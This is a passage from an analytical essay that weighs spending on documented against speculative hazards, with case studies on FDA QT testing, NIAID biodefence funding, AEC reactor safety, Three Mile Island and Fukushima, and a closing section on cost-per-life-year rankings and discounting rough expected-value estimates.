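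*The cost-effectiveness of periodic safety update reports for biologicals in Europe* (Bouvy, Ebbers and colleagues, 2013) applied methods similar to those of the 2012 analysis to surveillance. It studied the safety reports that companies must file regularly after approval for biologicals, which are medicines made from living cells, and found that the reports cost €342,110 per QALY. At the rates in the two analyses, €1 million buys 5.3 QALYs through the QT guideline and 2.9 through the safety reports, so moving money from looking for possible harms to recording actual ones would make things worse. The comparison is rough because the analyses cover different drugs and different risks, but a programme clearly isn't good value just because it deals with harm that has already happened.

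Premise 3 fails here as well. Drug companies pay for the QT study, and patients, insurers and health services pay for the ECGs. If regulators dropped the guideline, each of them would keep what it saved, and none of the money would go to the FDA's surveillance staff, just as motorists would keep the money if a government dropped a carbon tax.

Regulators have made the test cheaper without changing its aim. Since 2016, the FDA has let companies use ECGs from early clinical trials instead of running a separate study. A company normally has to test doses that produce at least twice the highest exposure expected in practice, and it then analyses how the QT interval changes as the drug's concentration rises. Applied Clinical Trials suggested the change could save over 80% of the cost. Since 2022, regulators have also formally accepted laboratory and animal tests as supporting evidence when the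 trial doses weren't high enough.

Ji and colleagues at the FDA examined 424 QT reports that the agency reviewed between 2016 and August 2024. Thorough QT studies fell from 75% of the reports in 2016 to 41% in 2023, while the cheaper substitute rose from 6% to 39%. Studies using the new analysis also needed fewer volunteers, with median reductions of 35% to 67% depending on the design.

These savings are real, but they don't reduce the largest cost that Bouvy and colleagues found, because patients who take a drug that fails the cheaper test still get ECGs. Ji and colleagues also note that no drug has left the American market because of torsades since the guideline took effect. We would expect this if the guideline worked, though better chemistry could have prevented some withdrawals without it.

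### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators, and five people died. The government responded by preparing for much larger biological attacks, which remained speculative. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) does much of the research on defending against such attacks. It is part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. NIAID's spending on biodefence rose from $42 million in the 2001 fiscal year to $1.6 billion in 2004.

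In March 2005, 758 microbiologists protested to the director of the NIH in *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni* (Altman, Bassler and colleagues), published in Science. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, was the main organiser. The signatories complained that biodefence was drawing money away from research that mattered more to public health, such as work on tuberculosis and antibiotic-resistant pneumonia (UCSF 2005, reporting on the six signatories on its staff). Miller reports in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 NIH scientists then joined the criticism and that Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers.

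The signatories had counted NIAID grants in two periods. The later period was eight months shorter, so the last column gives the change per year:

| Subject of the grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change in total | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microbes that could serve as weapons | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Other microbes that cause disease | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |
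| Model microbes, which biologists use to study how cells work | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |

The letter gave the changes in the totals, so it overstated both falls. But even after the correction they are substantial.

NIAID replied within two weeks. Its *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) criticised the counts and denied that the money could have gone to anything else.

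### What the grant counts can show

The letter's counts covered only grants that four review panels had assessed. According to NIAID, 21 panels were assessing its applications on the basic biology of bacteria in 2000, and 30 by 2004. A grant that moved to a panel outside the four would drop out of the letter's count even though the scientist still had the money. When NIAID included all the panels, it found that its awards in this field rose sharply when biodefence funding grew.

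The signatories had also searched for words in the summaries of grants. This can inflate the biodefence figure, because a scientist may mention plague in a summary without working on plague. NIAID's own budget and grant records look very different from the letter's:

| Fiscal year | Biodefence budget | Other budget | Biodefence grants | Other grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $33 million | $1,744 million | 82 | 3,168 |
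| 2001 | $42 million | $1,999 million | 95 | 3,242 |
| 2003 | $1,162 million | $2,445 million | 491 | 3,478 |
| 2004 | $1,600 million | $2,542 million | 741 | 3,376 |
| 2005 (planned) | $1,658 million | $2,646 million | 887 | 3,280 |

NIAID's research outside biodefence grew by 52% between 2000 and 2005, about as fast as the rest of the NIH. If the rest of the NIH is a fair baseline, biodefence displaced very little of that research. As with climate aid, a critic who expected faster growth would conclude from the same accounts that it displaced more.

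The number of other grants did fall by 198, or about 6%, between 2003 and 2005. NIAID blamed rising costs, and its figures partly support this. The average cost of these grants rose 16% in two years, from about $426,000 to $495,000. That is well above general inflation, so NIAID must also have been paying for larger or more expensive projects.

NIAID's total for "other" research could also rise while research on ordinary bacteria shrank, because it covers everything outside biodefence, including the institute's very large HIV programme. NIAID partly answered this with figures for particular diseases between 2000 and 2004. Spending on tuberculosis research rose by 105%, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that tuberculosis had lost out. Spending on malaria research rose by 40%, slightly less than the 46% for all non-biodefence work. NIAID's reply is weakest on model microbes, which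 had the steepest fall in the letter's figures, because NIAID published no separate figure for them.

Miller, in *Biodefense spending by the numbers*, combined both sets of data and concluded that they gave no clear picture. The letter's figures don't establish that NIAID cut its ordinary research by a quarter or more, because NIAID's complete records show a much smaller fall. But NIAID's totals don't prove that no field of microbiology lost money.

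### Where the $1.5 billion could have gone

NIAID's other argument directly addresses premise 3. The institute received about $1.5 billion in new biodefence money in the 2003 fiscal year. It reported that the government had already decided to spend this money on biodefence and had only to choose whether the NIH, the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security would get it. Without biodefence, the NIH would have had $1.5 billion less.

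NIAID had an interest in saying so, but the timing supports the claim. The money arrived in one large step soon after the attacks, and the rest of the institute's budget grew by 13.6% that same year, faster than in either of the next two years. If Zerhouni had refused the money, tuberculosis researchers would probably have gained almost nothing, far less than the 67 cents per withdrawn dollar needed in the earlier hypothetical example.

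The argument weakens with time. After 2003 the NIH budget grew slowly, and Congress had to decide each year whether to keep paying for biodefence. By then the $1.6 billion was a regular part of one institute's budget, and it's easier to imagine Congress dividing that money differently than money approved suddenly after an attack. Fang and Casadevall (2009) report that the NIH budget lost 13% of its value to inflation over five years, and that the number of R01 grants, the standard award for a scientist's own idea, fell by 46% between 2000 and 2007. They blame shrinking budgets and a greater emphasis on priorities that the agency sets centrally. Biodefence was one such priority, but their figure covers all of medicine, so we can't tell from it how much of the fall was due to biodefence.

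The earmark also covered more than the word "biodefence" suggests. NIAID's list of dangerous microbes had more than 50 entries, including influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis and the bacteria behind ordinary food poisoning. Between 2000 and 2004, research on Salmonella rose by 270% and research on Shigella, which causes dysentery, by 560%, and much of the money came from biodefence. NIAID also said that its general funds had paid for work on anthrax and plague before 2003. Once biodefence money took over that work, the general funds were free for other microbes. This is the same leak as in the bridge example, and here it benefited research on documented hazards.

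The leak also distorts the grant counts, because an anthrax project that NIAID transferred to the biodefence budget was only relabelled, as some climate aid has been. A critic of an earmark may achieve more by persuading officials to define it broadly than by persuading them to abolish it.

Scientists can change fields even when money can't be reassigned. The letter complained that investigators and institutions, as well as funds, were leaving ordinary microbiology. NIAID didn't deny that researchers were changing fields, but answered that they were still adding to knowledge about infectious disease and that flu researchers had been well placed to help when the SARS virus appeared. This is a reasonable defence if the skills carry over, but a laboratory that switches from pneumonia to anthrax still does less work on pneumonia for the time being.

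A later analysis suggests that the new money also bought less research per dollar. *Pathogen Security* reviews work by Dias and colleagues, who compared scientific papers with funding before and after 2002, when new security rules for dangerous microbes came in. They used Klebsiella pneumoniae, a common cause of pneumonia that the rules didn't cover, as a control:

| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 |
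|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 |
| Klebsiella (control) | 26 | 17 |

The total number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose, but the cost per paper also rose, by a factor of 5.7 for anthrax and 2.3 for Ebola, compared with about 1.5 for the control. Dias and colleagues acknowledged that their data were uncertain. Security rules may not explain the whole difference, because some of the money may have gone to secure laboratories or vaccine development, neither of which produces many papers at first.

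Papers are a poor measure of protection against an attack. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, reviewed the programme ten years after the anthrax letters. By then, NIAID had spent an average of $1.6 billion a year on biodefence since 2004, and experts still disagreed about whether the country was any safer.

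## Which hazards nuclear safety treated as speculative

Premise 4 of the opportunity-cost argument is that moving the money to the documented hazard would do more good. Critics often support this by sorting hazards into documented and speculative, and putting the documented ones first. That works only if people can sort hazards reliably before the worst has happened, and if the sorting shows where work is most needed. American reactor engineers had to try this kind of sorting in the 1960s, with almost no accidents to learn from.

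### Operating reactors and the breeder

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. Most of the plants it licensed were light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel even after the reactor shuts down. If a pipe breaks and the water escapes, the fuel can melt within minutes and release radioactive gas. An emergency cooling system is supposed to flood the core with fresh water before that happens.

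In the mid-1960s, manufacturers began to sell much larger plants, but nobody had tested an emergency cooling system under real accident conditions. *The Shaw Effect* (2024), Idaho National Laboratory's history of the AEC's test site in Idaho, describes the experiment that engineers planned in response. In the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), which they expected to run in the winter of 1968, they would break a coolant pipe in a small reactor, hold back the emergency water and study the fuel as it melted.

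The nuclear industry considered a meltdown a speculative hazard. Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry task force on reactor safety, complained that the AEC put too much effort into "accidents which have only a remote probability of occurrence" and wanted more work on preventing "realistic" ones. Milton Shaw, the AEC's director of reactor development from late 1964, also thought it was a waste of money to study how a meltdown would unfold moment by moment, because good engineering would prevent one. According to *How Milton Shaw Blew Nuclear Safety*, a hostile 2010 blog post, he saw light-water reactors as a mature technology on which safety research was reaching diminishing returns. This argument about marginal value is reasonable if the remaining questions are small.

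Shaw was more enthusiastic about the fast breeder, a reactor that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. The AEC's commissioners and the congressional committee that oversaw them shared his enthusiasm because they expected the breeder to provide almost unlimited energy. But the breeder had its own safety problems, and the same budget had to pay for research on them.

*Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992), a history sponsored by the AEC's successor, reports that the AEC spent more than $30 million a year on light-water safety research in the mid-1960s and about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. Breeder safety research received $5.2 million in fiscal year 1969 and $7 million in 1970. The two programmes together cost about $30 million in 1970, roughly what light-water research alone had cost a few years earlier. That is close to the fixed-budget case, in which the displacement rate d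 is 1.

The White House budget office had refused the increases the AEC wanted, and Shaw took money from light-water research rather than slow the breeder. Premise 3 was also true here, because Shaw's office controlled both programmes and the commissioners could have ordered him to move the money back.

Robert Gillette, a reporter for *Science*, made a more serious allegation in a series of articles in 1972. According to the summary in Primack and von Hippel's *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (1974), Shaw's office diverted or failed to spend $12 million that Congress had appropriated for reactor safety research between 1965 and 1968, and some of it went to developing the breeder. This was 8.5% of the appropriation, which implies a total of about $35 million a year and fits Walker's figures well. But the $12 million includes both diverted and unspent funds,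 so it doesn't measure how much went to the breeder.

The cuts were only part of the reason for the lack of test results. By early 1970, the AEC did not expect the main LOFT experiments to begin until late 1974. Walker blames poor management by the contractor, Phillips Petroleum, and a 1967 change in the project's purpose that virtually halted construction for two years. Shaw's strict quality standards added to the delay. Walker doubts that tight budgets were the main cause of the delay. Tight budgets did more obvious damage to smaller projects, some of which the AEC suspended or ended.

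One of those smaller projects soon changed the argument. In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four tests on an electrically heated model with a core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the coolant escape through a break and then injected emergency water, but steam pressure kept the water out of the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break. The tests showed that nobody could predict with confidence that emergency cooling systems would work in real reactors. They didn't prove that those systems would fail, because the model was crude, with one coolant loop where a commercial plant has two to four.

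The AEC could not easily find out more. The researchers had already dismantled the model to build a better one, and there was no money to reassemble it. Eight of the 12 people who worked on such tests in Idaho were about to lose their jobs. The AEC's chairman asked the budget office for emergency funds and got $2 million, but Shaw's superior thought the agency needed another $30 million to $40 million. A cheap experiment had raised a large question, which counts against Shaw's view that returns were diminishing.

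### What the cooling hearings revealed

In June 1971, the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling without waiting for its own experts to finish their review. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at MIT, and other opponents challenged the rules, and the AEC opened national hearings in January 1972.

The opponents obtained internal memos and questioned the AEC's own researchers. Before the rules came out, two of the agency's regulatory experts, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had told their superiors that the computer programs behind the rules were not good enough to use for licensing plants. P. L. Rittenhouse, a metallurgist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, testified that many colleagues shared his doubts, and read out 28 names. The AEC had cancelled his laboratory's tests on overheated fuel rods in June 1971, soon after the rods began to swell and burst at temperatures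 that the rules allowed.

J. Curtis Haire, who managed the safety programme in Idaho, testified that Shaw's office had made his laboratory remove nearly all discussion of what the failed cooling tests meant for real reactors. When a lawyer asked whether he was censoring reports, Shaw accepted the word and defended the practice. Haire later lost his post, though officials denied that this was a reprisal.

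Money was only part of the problem, as it was at the Food and Drug Administration thirty years later, because the results of any extra tests would have gone to an office that didn't want to publicise them. The AEC adopted slightly stricter rules in December 1973. By then a new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, had taken light-water safety research away from Shaw's office, and Shaw had resigned.

Walker thinks the public debate exaggerated the technical danger, and notes that the open questions about emergency cooling eventually proved solvable. The known harm from the neglect was therefore years of uncertainty about plants that utilities were already building. By 1972, reactors in operation, under construction or on order had capacity equal to about 40% of all American generating capacity in 1970.

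The episode supports critics who object that work on future systems takes money from work on existing ones. It gives much less support to dividing hazards into documented and speculative. No commercial light-water reactor had yet melted down, so the hazard that deserved the money was speculative too. It deserved priority because utilities were building dozens of these plants, and design mistakes would be hard to correct after construction.

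### A small leak at Three Mile Island

After the hearings, regulators took the loss of cooling water more seriously, but they focused mostly on the sudden break of the largest coolant pipe. With no record of real accidents to study, they had chosen this break as the worst possible equipment failure. They reasoned that a plant that could survive it could survive anything smaller.

*Attitudes and Practices*, part of the official report on the Three Mile Island accident, explains why it was a mistake to assume that a plant safe against a large break was also safe against a small one. A large break drains the reactor so quickly that automatic equipment has to respond. A small leak develops slowly, so the operators have time to intervene and to make mistakes.

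At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a minor fault occurred at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Kemeny (1979), in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, describes how quickly it became a national crisis. John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, led the 12-member commission that President Carter appointed to investigate. The accident went roughly as follows:

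1. Pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut down as designed.
2. The valve should have closed again after a few seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it.
3. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed. The operators believed the light.
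4. Emergency pumps started automatically. The operators misread their instruments, thought that the reactor had too much water, and cut back the flow.
5. The leak continued for more than two hours. Part of the core was left without water, and much of the fuel melted.

The emergency cooling system that had caused much argument in 1972 was working until the operators turned it down. The plant's written procedure for a stuck valve contained no warning that they could be losing coolant.

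The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) blamed people more than equipment. As Physics Today reported, the commission found that the operators' mistakes had turned an incident into a serious accident, but traced those mistakes to weak training, unclear procedures and a badly designed control room. It also found that the industry had failed to learn from earlier incidents. In September 1977, the same kind of valve that later stuck open at Three Mile Island had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and escaped damage.

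The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, shared the blame. The President's Commission found that the NRC had given too little attention in its licensing reviews to small leaks and how likely they were. It also criticised the NRC's habit of labelling a problem "generic" if it affected several plants. The label, it explained, allowed the NRC to license an individual plant without solving the problem.

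Critics of speculative work can fairly cite this case. Engineers had concentrated on a dramatic accident that had never happened and paid too little attention to a valve that had already failed. The case also makes Rockwell's old complaint about remote accidents more credible, although he had used it to question how much safety research the AEC needed.

However, some of the best advance warning came from highly theoretical work. In 1972 the AEC commissioned the Reactor Safety Study, directed by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, to estimate the probability of accidents that had never occurred. The study, published in 1975, found that small leaks contributed more to the risk of a core meltdown than large pipe breaks did, and that human error also contributed a good deal.

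Few people acted on the Reactor Safety Study's findings. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes the study's scathing reception. Reviewers found incomplete data, faulty calculations and misleading comparisons between nuclear and other risks, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew part of its support. The Three Mile Island accident about ten weeks later restored the study's reputation.

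A funder in 1975 who backed only documented hazards would probably have rejected the study, because it used an untried method to calculate the odds of hypothetical accidents. Yet the study drew attention to an ordinary fault that regulators' focus on their worst case had obscured.

The Three Mile Island accident did little direct harm to health. Devanney, in *TMI Lessons*, notes that nobody could detect any radiation injury to the public. The accident therefore showed how a reactor could melt down, but the mass casualties people feared remained speculative.

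### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi plant stood on Japan's Pacific coast, with its main buildings about 10 metres above sea level. In 2002, a government panel of earthquake experts concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench offshore. It put the chance for any one stretch at about 6% within 30 years. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had a subsidiary calculate what such an earthquake would do to the site, and in 2008 the subsidiary reported that the tsunami could reach 15.7 metres.

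Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, received the estimate that summer. In July he decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers check the method and to take no protective measures in the meantime. The society had not settled the question by 11 March 2011, when a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres over the site. The water disabled the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

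TEPCO had other demands on its money and engineers in 2008. An earthquake in July 2007 had shut down all seven reactors at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, and the company had just made its first annual loss in 28 years. Its engineers were also checking the company's plants against new earthquake standards. A sea wall at Fukushima would have cost tens of billions of yen, or hundreds of millions of dollars, and taken about four years to build.

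This resembles the reversed opportunity-cost argument, in which work on a recorded harm displaces preparation for a possible one. The evidence is circumstantial, though, because no account shows that TEPCO took money from the sea wall to pay for earthquake repairs. Some of the earthquake work even helped in the disaster, since staff ran the response from an earthquake-resistant emergency centre that the company built at Fukushima after 2007 and opened in 2010.

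A 6% chance over 30 years is about 0.2% a year. A manager who expected the engineers' review to take three years could therefore put the risk of waiting at only about 0.6%. But a 0.6% chance of a disaster that costs $200 billion is an expected loss of $1.2 billion, more than the wall would probably have cost. Since the wall would not have been ready in time anyway, that loss is better compared with the cost of quicker measures, such as waterproofing the generator rooms.

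In 2012, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the disaster man-made and said that TEPCO and the regulators should have foreseen it. The courts have disagreed with each other:

| Date | Court | Type of case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court | Criminal | Acquitted three former executives |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Shareholders' lawsuit | Ordered former executives to pay damages |
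| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Criminal | Made the acquittal of two of them final |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Shareholders' lawsuit | Overturned the 2022 ruling |

The prosecution concerned 44 deaths, mainly of sick and elderly evacuees. World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives* reports that the judge acquitted the executives on the grounds that they could not have foreseen such an earthquake. The Supreme Court agreed that a tsunami of that size was unforeseeable, Newsday reports. One of the three, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died by then.

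The 2022 ruling is the strongest legal statement of the opposite view. The judges considered the government panel's assessment scientifically reliable because leading researchers had produced it, and they reached a similar conclusion about the 15.7-metre estimate. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), they called Muto's delay "unforgivable". They also thought that waterproofing the main buildings might well have prevented the accident. The 48 shareholders who had brought the case lost on appeal, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*.

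A funder can support research on a hazard without deciding which court was right. A criminal court decides whether a danger was so clear that a person deserves punishment for ignoring it, and a civil court decides whether he should pay for the damage. Research can be worth funding long before a danger is that clear, because nobody knows yet whether it is real.

Fukushima is good evidence that a hazard shouldn't be ignored just because the estimate of it comes from a model. It is weaker evidence for spending more on research, since TEPCO already had the estimate and responded by commissioning further study, while the plant lacked watertight doors and generators on higher ground.

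It's also unclear whether the tsunami was a speculative hazard. Nothing like it had struck the site in the plant's 40 years, but a huge tsunami had flooded the coast farther north in 869, and geologists had found the sand it left behind. A company that counted only its own site's history would have called the hazard speculative, even though a geologist could have called it documented based on the longer record.

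### Cases chosen with hindsight

All three episodes are well known because an accident or a public dispute followed, so they are a biased sample. Suppose, using invented numbers, that engineers around the world issue 50 warnings like the one at Fukushima, that each would cost $300 million to act on, and that one unheeded warning ends in a $200 billion disaster. Acting on all 50 would have cost $15 billion, which is worthwhile if it prevents the disaster. If there were 5,000 such warnings, acting on them all would have cost $1.5 trillion, far more than the disaster. A historian who studied only the disaster would find the same ignored warning in both cases.

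Hindsight also affects how we judge spending on the breeder. Congress stopped funding the country's main breeder project in 1983, and American utilities never built a commercial fleet, so the money Shaw protected now looks wasted. In 1970, many people expected uranium to run short and thought the breeder was essential. If they had been right, historians might now praise Shaw for planning ahead.

Wellock similarly complains that, because the Reactor Safety Study came to look prophetic, historians of risk assessment have used a "narrative of inevitability" that hides how doubtful its sponsors were. Stephen Hanauer, a senior AEC adviser, had wondered whether the agency should dare to attempt such a study before it knew how. If the next accident had begun with a large pipe break, the study might have been remembered as an expensive embarrassment.

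Comparing plants that faced the same event avoids some of this bias. The Onagawa plant was closer to the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima and was hit by a tsunami about 13 metres high, but its builders had put it on ground nearly 15 metres above the sea, and its reactors shut down safely. This is decent evidence that precaution was possible with the knowledge of the time, but it doesn't show how many companies have paid for high ground and never needed it.

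### Ranking hazards by estimated risk

The Reactor Safety Study gave regulators a way to compare hazards without sorting them into two groups first. An analyst lists the events that could start an accident and estimates how often each would occur. She then works out the chance that pumps, valves and operators would fail to stop it. Multiplying the two gives the event's contribution to the risk of a melted core. Here is an invented plant:

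| Starting event | Frequency per year | Chance that the core then melts | Expected meltdowns per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large pipe break | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| Small leak | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 | 20 |
| Flood above the sea wall | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2 | 25 |

The large break is the most dramatic equipment failure, but it accounts for only about 2% of the total of 46. The leak matters more because it happens more often, and the flood matters most because it can disable all the safety equipment at once. A full assessment would also estimate how much radiation each accident would release and how many people it would harm.

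This approach is called risk-informed regulation. A regulator can use the results to inspect the most important equipment more often and relax rules on equipment that hardly affects the risk. E&E News' *NRC historian details ‘safe enough’ reactor debate* contrasts it with an older strategy, defence in depth, in which designers assume things will go wrong and add several independent layers of protection. The NRC uses both. *Book Review*, a review of Wellock's history *Safe Enough?* on the forum LessWrong, takes the book's message to be that regulators made many mistakes but gradually improved, largely because they got better at measuring risk.

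The ranking is only as reliable as its least certain number, the frequency of extreme floods. Engineers can count small leaks at working plants, but they have to infer flood frequency from geology and models. Suppose the true frequency in the example could be anywhere between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in a million. At the high end, floods would cause 250 meltdowns per million years, or 92% of the total. At the low end, they would cause half a meltdown, or 2%. The plant's owner can't tell from the table whether to spend the next million on the sea wall or on training operators to recognise a leak.

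If the analyst leaves floods out because nobody has recorded one at the site, the analysis counts their contribution to the risk as zero, and the small leak appears to account for 95% of the risk. The analyst has then restored the old division between documented and speculative hazards without having to defend it. A careful analyst would include the flood with its full range of estimates. The width of that range is a reason to fund research on tsunamis, provided the owner would act on the result.

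Even a correct ranking of risks compares only their size, and the largest risk may be the most expensive to reduce. A funder can still use the ranking to see where there is most to gain, which the labels "present" and "speculative" don't show.

American rules are changing in two ways that affect this approach. A 2019 law requires the NRC to write risk-informed rules for advanced reactors by the end of 2027, which gives estimated risk a larger role for designs with little or no operating history. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. In the order, he asked for oversight that responds to "credible risks", but regulators in 1978 would have considered the large pipe break more credible than a stuck valve.

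The order leaves the calculations in place, and a deadline may be harmless where a design is familiar and the data are good. The danger is greater for new designs, whose rare failures take longest to analyse. In 1979, the President's Commission found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not made overall safety its primary concern. A fixed deadline for licences adds to the pressure to put licensing first.

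## Comparing a measured benefit with an estimated one

Under premise 4, a critic who wants to move money has to sort hazards and also compare m_P, the marginal value of present work, with m_S, the marginal value of speculative work. Researchers can often measure m_P, at least roughly, but they have to estimate m_S from a chain of guesses.

### Sixty thousand lives a year

In *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), Tammy Tengs and John Graham of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis estimated how many more lives Americans could save with the money they already spent on saving lives.

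*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams and colleagues, 1995) collected estimates from published economic studies of the cost of saving one year of life through 587 measures. The median was $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Of the three, controlling toxic substances is the most like work on speculative hazards, because analysts usually have to infer the number of deaths from animal tests or studies of exposed workers.

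For 185 of the measures, Tengs and Graham had national figures for costs and benefits. In a later report for NCPA, the National Center for Policy Analysis, Tengs explained the method:

1. Experts estimated how many of the people who could benefit from a measure actually received it. For example, 80% of black newborns were screened for sickle cell disease.
2. Tengs and Graham multiplied the cost of the full programme by that share. Screening every black newborn would have cost $226,876 a year, so they put current spending at about $181,500.
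3. They added up current spending on all the measures, then spent the same total again on paper, starting with the measure that saved a year of life most cheaply and working down until the money ran out.

Tengs also tried other spending rules on ten of the measures, which together cost about $210 million a year:

| How to spend the $210 million | Life-years saved |
|---|---|
| As Americans actually spent it | 7,645 |
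| Measures that save the most life-years first | 8,357 |
| Cheapest programmes first | 8,367 |
| Measures that affect the most people first | 8,999 |
| Lowest cost per life-year first | 9,325 |

The full set of 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures first would have saved 1,230,000 years. Tengs and Graham translated the gain into 60,200 more lives a year. Americans could also have saved the same number of lives while spending $31.1 billion less. This reduction is larger than the original $21.4 billion because some measures, such as advising pregnant women to stop smoking, save more in medical bills than they cost.

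The best list would save a year of life for about $17,400 on average, but the last measures on it would cost about $600,000 for each year saved.

### Money that nobody was spending

In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, the law professor Lisa Heinzerling (2002) objected that much of the spending counted in the study never took place. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would have been responsible for. The EPA had put only 11 into effect. It had rejected or never proposed most of the other 79, often because they cost too much.

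Tengs testified that the study had treated only 20 of the 185 measures as completely unused, so it must have counted at least 59 of the 79 missing rules as partly or fully in force. Tengs and Graham could then reallocate the cost of those rules on paper, even though no company had ever paid it.

Asbestos is the clearest case. The study included bans on 31 asbestos products, but the EPA never banned ten of them, and a 1991 court decision overturned the other 21 bans. Yet Tengs's report for NCPA refers to the "current practice" of banning asbestos in brake blocks.

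Tengs replied that companies might have adopted some of the measures voluntarily, and that the experts had thought so. Heinzerling found this implausible for controls that cost millions of dollars for each year of life saved, since a company would pay the whole cost while the public got most of the benefit. Tengs and Graham had not published their estimates of how widely each measure was used, and did not answer her requests for them.

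Heinzerling's objection weakens the claims made about regulation more than it weakens the total. Graham had told Congress that the pattern of spending amounted to "statistical murder", and used the 60,000 lives to argue for reforming federal regulation. But all 139 government regulations in the data together cost $4.11 billion, so phantom rules can account for at most a fifth of the $21.4 billion. Heinzerling also points out that more than half of the possible gain was in medicine and only about 5%, or roughly 3,000 lives, was in toxin control. Most of the gain would therefore have come from choosing better among measures against well-known causes of death, and giving up on the uncertain hazards would have added little.

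Premise 3 is a problem even for the rules that were in force. Tengs suggested moving $45,000 a year from emission controls at phosphorus plants to screening the remaining newborns, who would gain 192 years of life in total. But the plants' owners pay for those controls, so they would keep the money if the government relaxed the rule, as with the QT guideline.

Heinzerling made two further criticisms that matter for comparisons with long-horizon work. The study counted only deaths, so it gave no credit for preventing birth defects or damage to ecosystems. It also discounted future life-years by 5% a year. At that rate, the deaths of a billion people 500 years from now count for less than one death today, so research on a distant catastrophe could never appear worthwhile.

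The underlying idea still has wide support. The prominent economists Arrow, Cropper and colleagues also thought that moving money between regulations could save many lives at lower cost. Graham, who had spent five years reviewing regulations at the White House, added in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* that comparing costs with benefits had helped protect valuable safety rules as well as block poor ones.

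### Expected value and rough estimates

Tengs and Graham could rank their measures because each had a figure for life-years saved. For a speculative hazard, analysts usually substitute expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A grant with a 1% chance of saving 10,000 people, and no effect otherwise, has an expected value of 100 lives. By that standard, it is better than a vaccination programme that is certain to save 90.

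The trouble is that the 1% may be a guess. If the true chance is 0.01%, the grant is worth one life.

A funder who always picks the highest estimate will also be disappointed on average, even if no single estimate is biased. Suppose 100 proposals are each worth exactly 1 unit, and analysts' estimates typically miss by 10 units in either direction. The highest estimate will usually be around 26 units, but the funder who picks that proposal will get only 1.

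Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), proposed a correction in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally*. Before looking at an estimate, a funder should ask how much good projects of this kind usually do. This is her prior. She should then combine the prior with the estimate and give more weight to whichever is more precise. If both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the adjusted value is

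(prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly the size of a typical miss. Take a prior with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so that most projects are worth between 0 and 2:

| Estimate | Error variance | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 2 |
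| 100 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.01 |
| 100 | 1 | 50% | 50.5 |

In the first row, the estimate is as precise as the prior, so the answer lies halfway between 1 and 3. In the second row, the estimate could easily be wrong by 100, so it should barely change the funder's expectation that the benefit is near 1. She should therefore prefer the project with the estimate of 3.

More evidence can reduce the discount. A follow-up post from GiveWell uses the same mathematics to explain why examining a charity from several angles is useful. Two independent estimates of 3, each with an error variance of 1, give an adjusted value of 2.33 instead of 2. For the rough estimate of 100, however, the funder would need 10,000 equally rough, independent estimates of 100 to reach an adjusted value of 50.5. Ten papers that repeat one argument for an AI catastrophe count as roughly one estimate, because a flaw in the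 argument would affect all ten.

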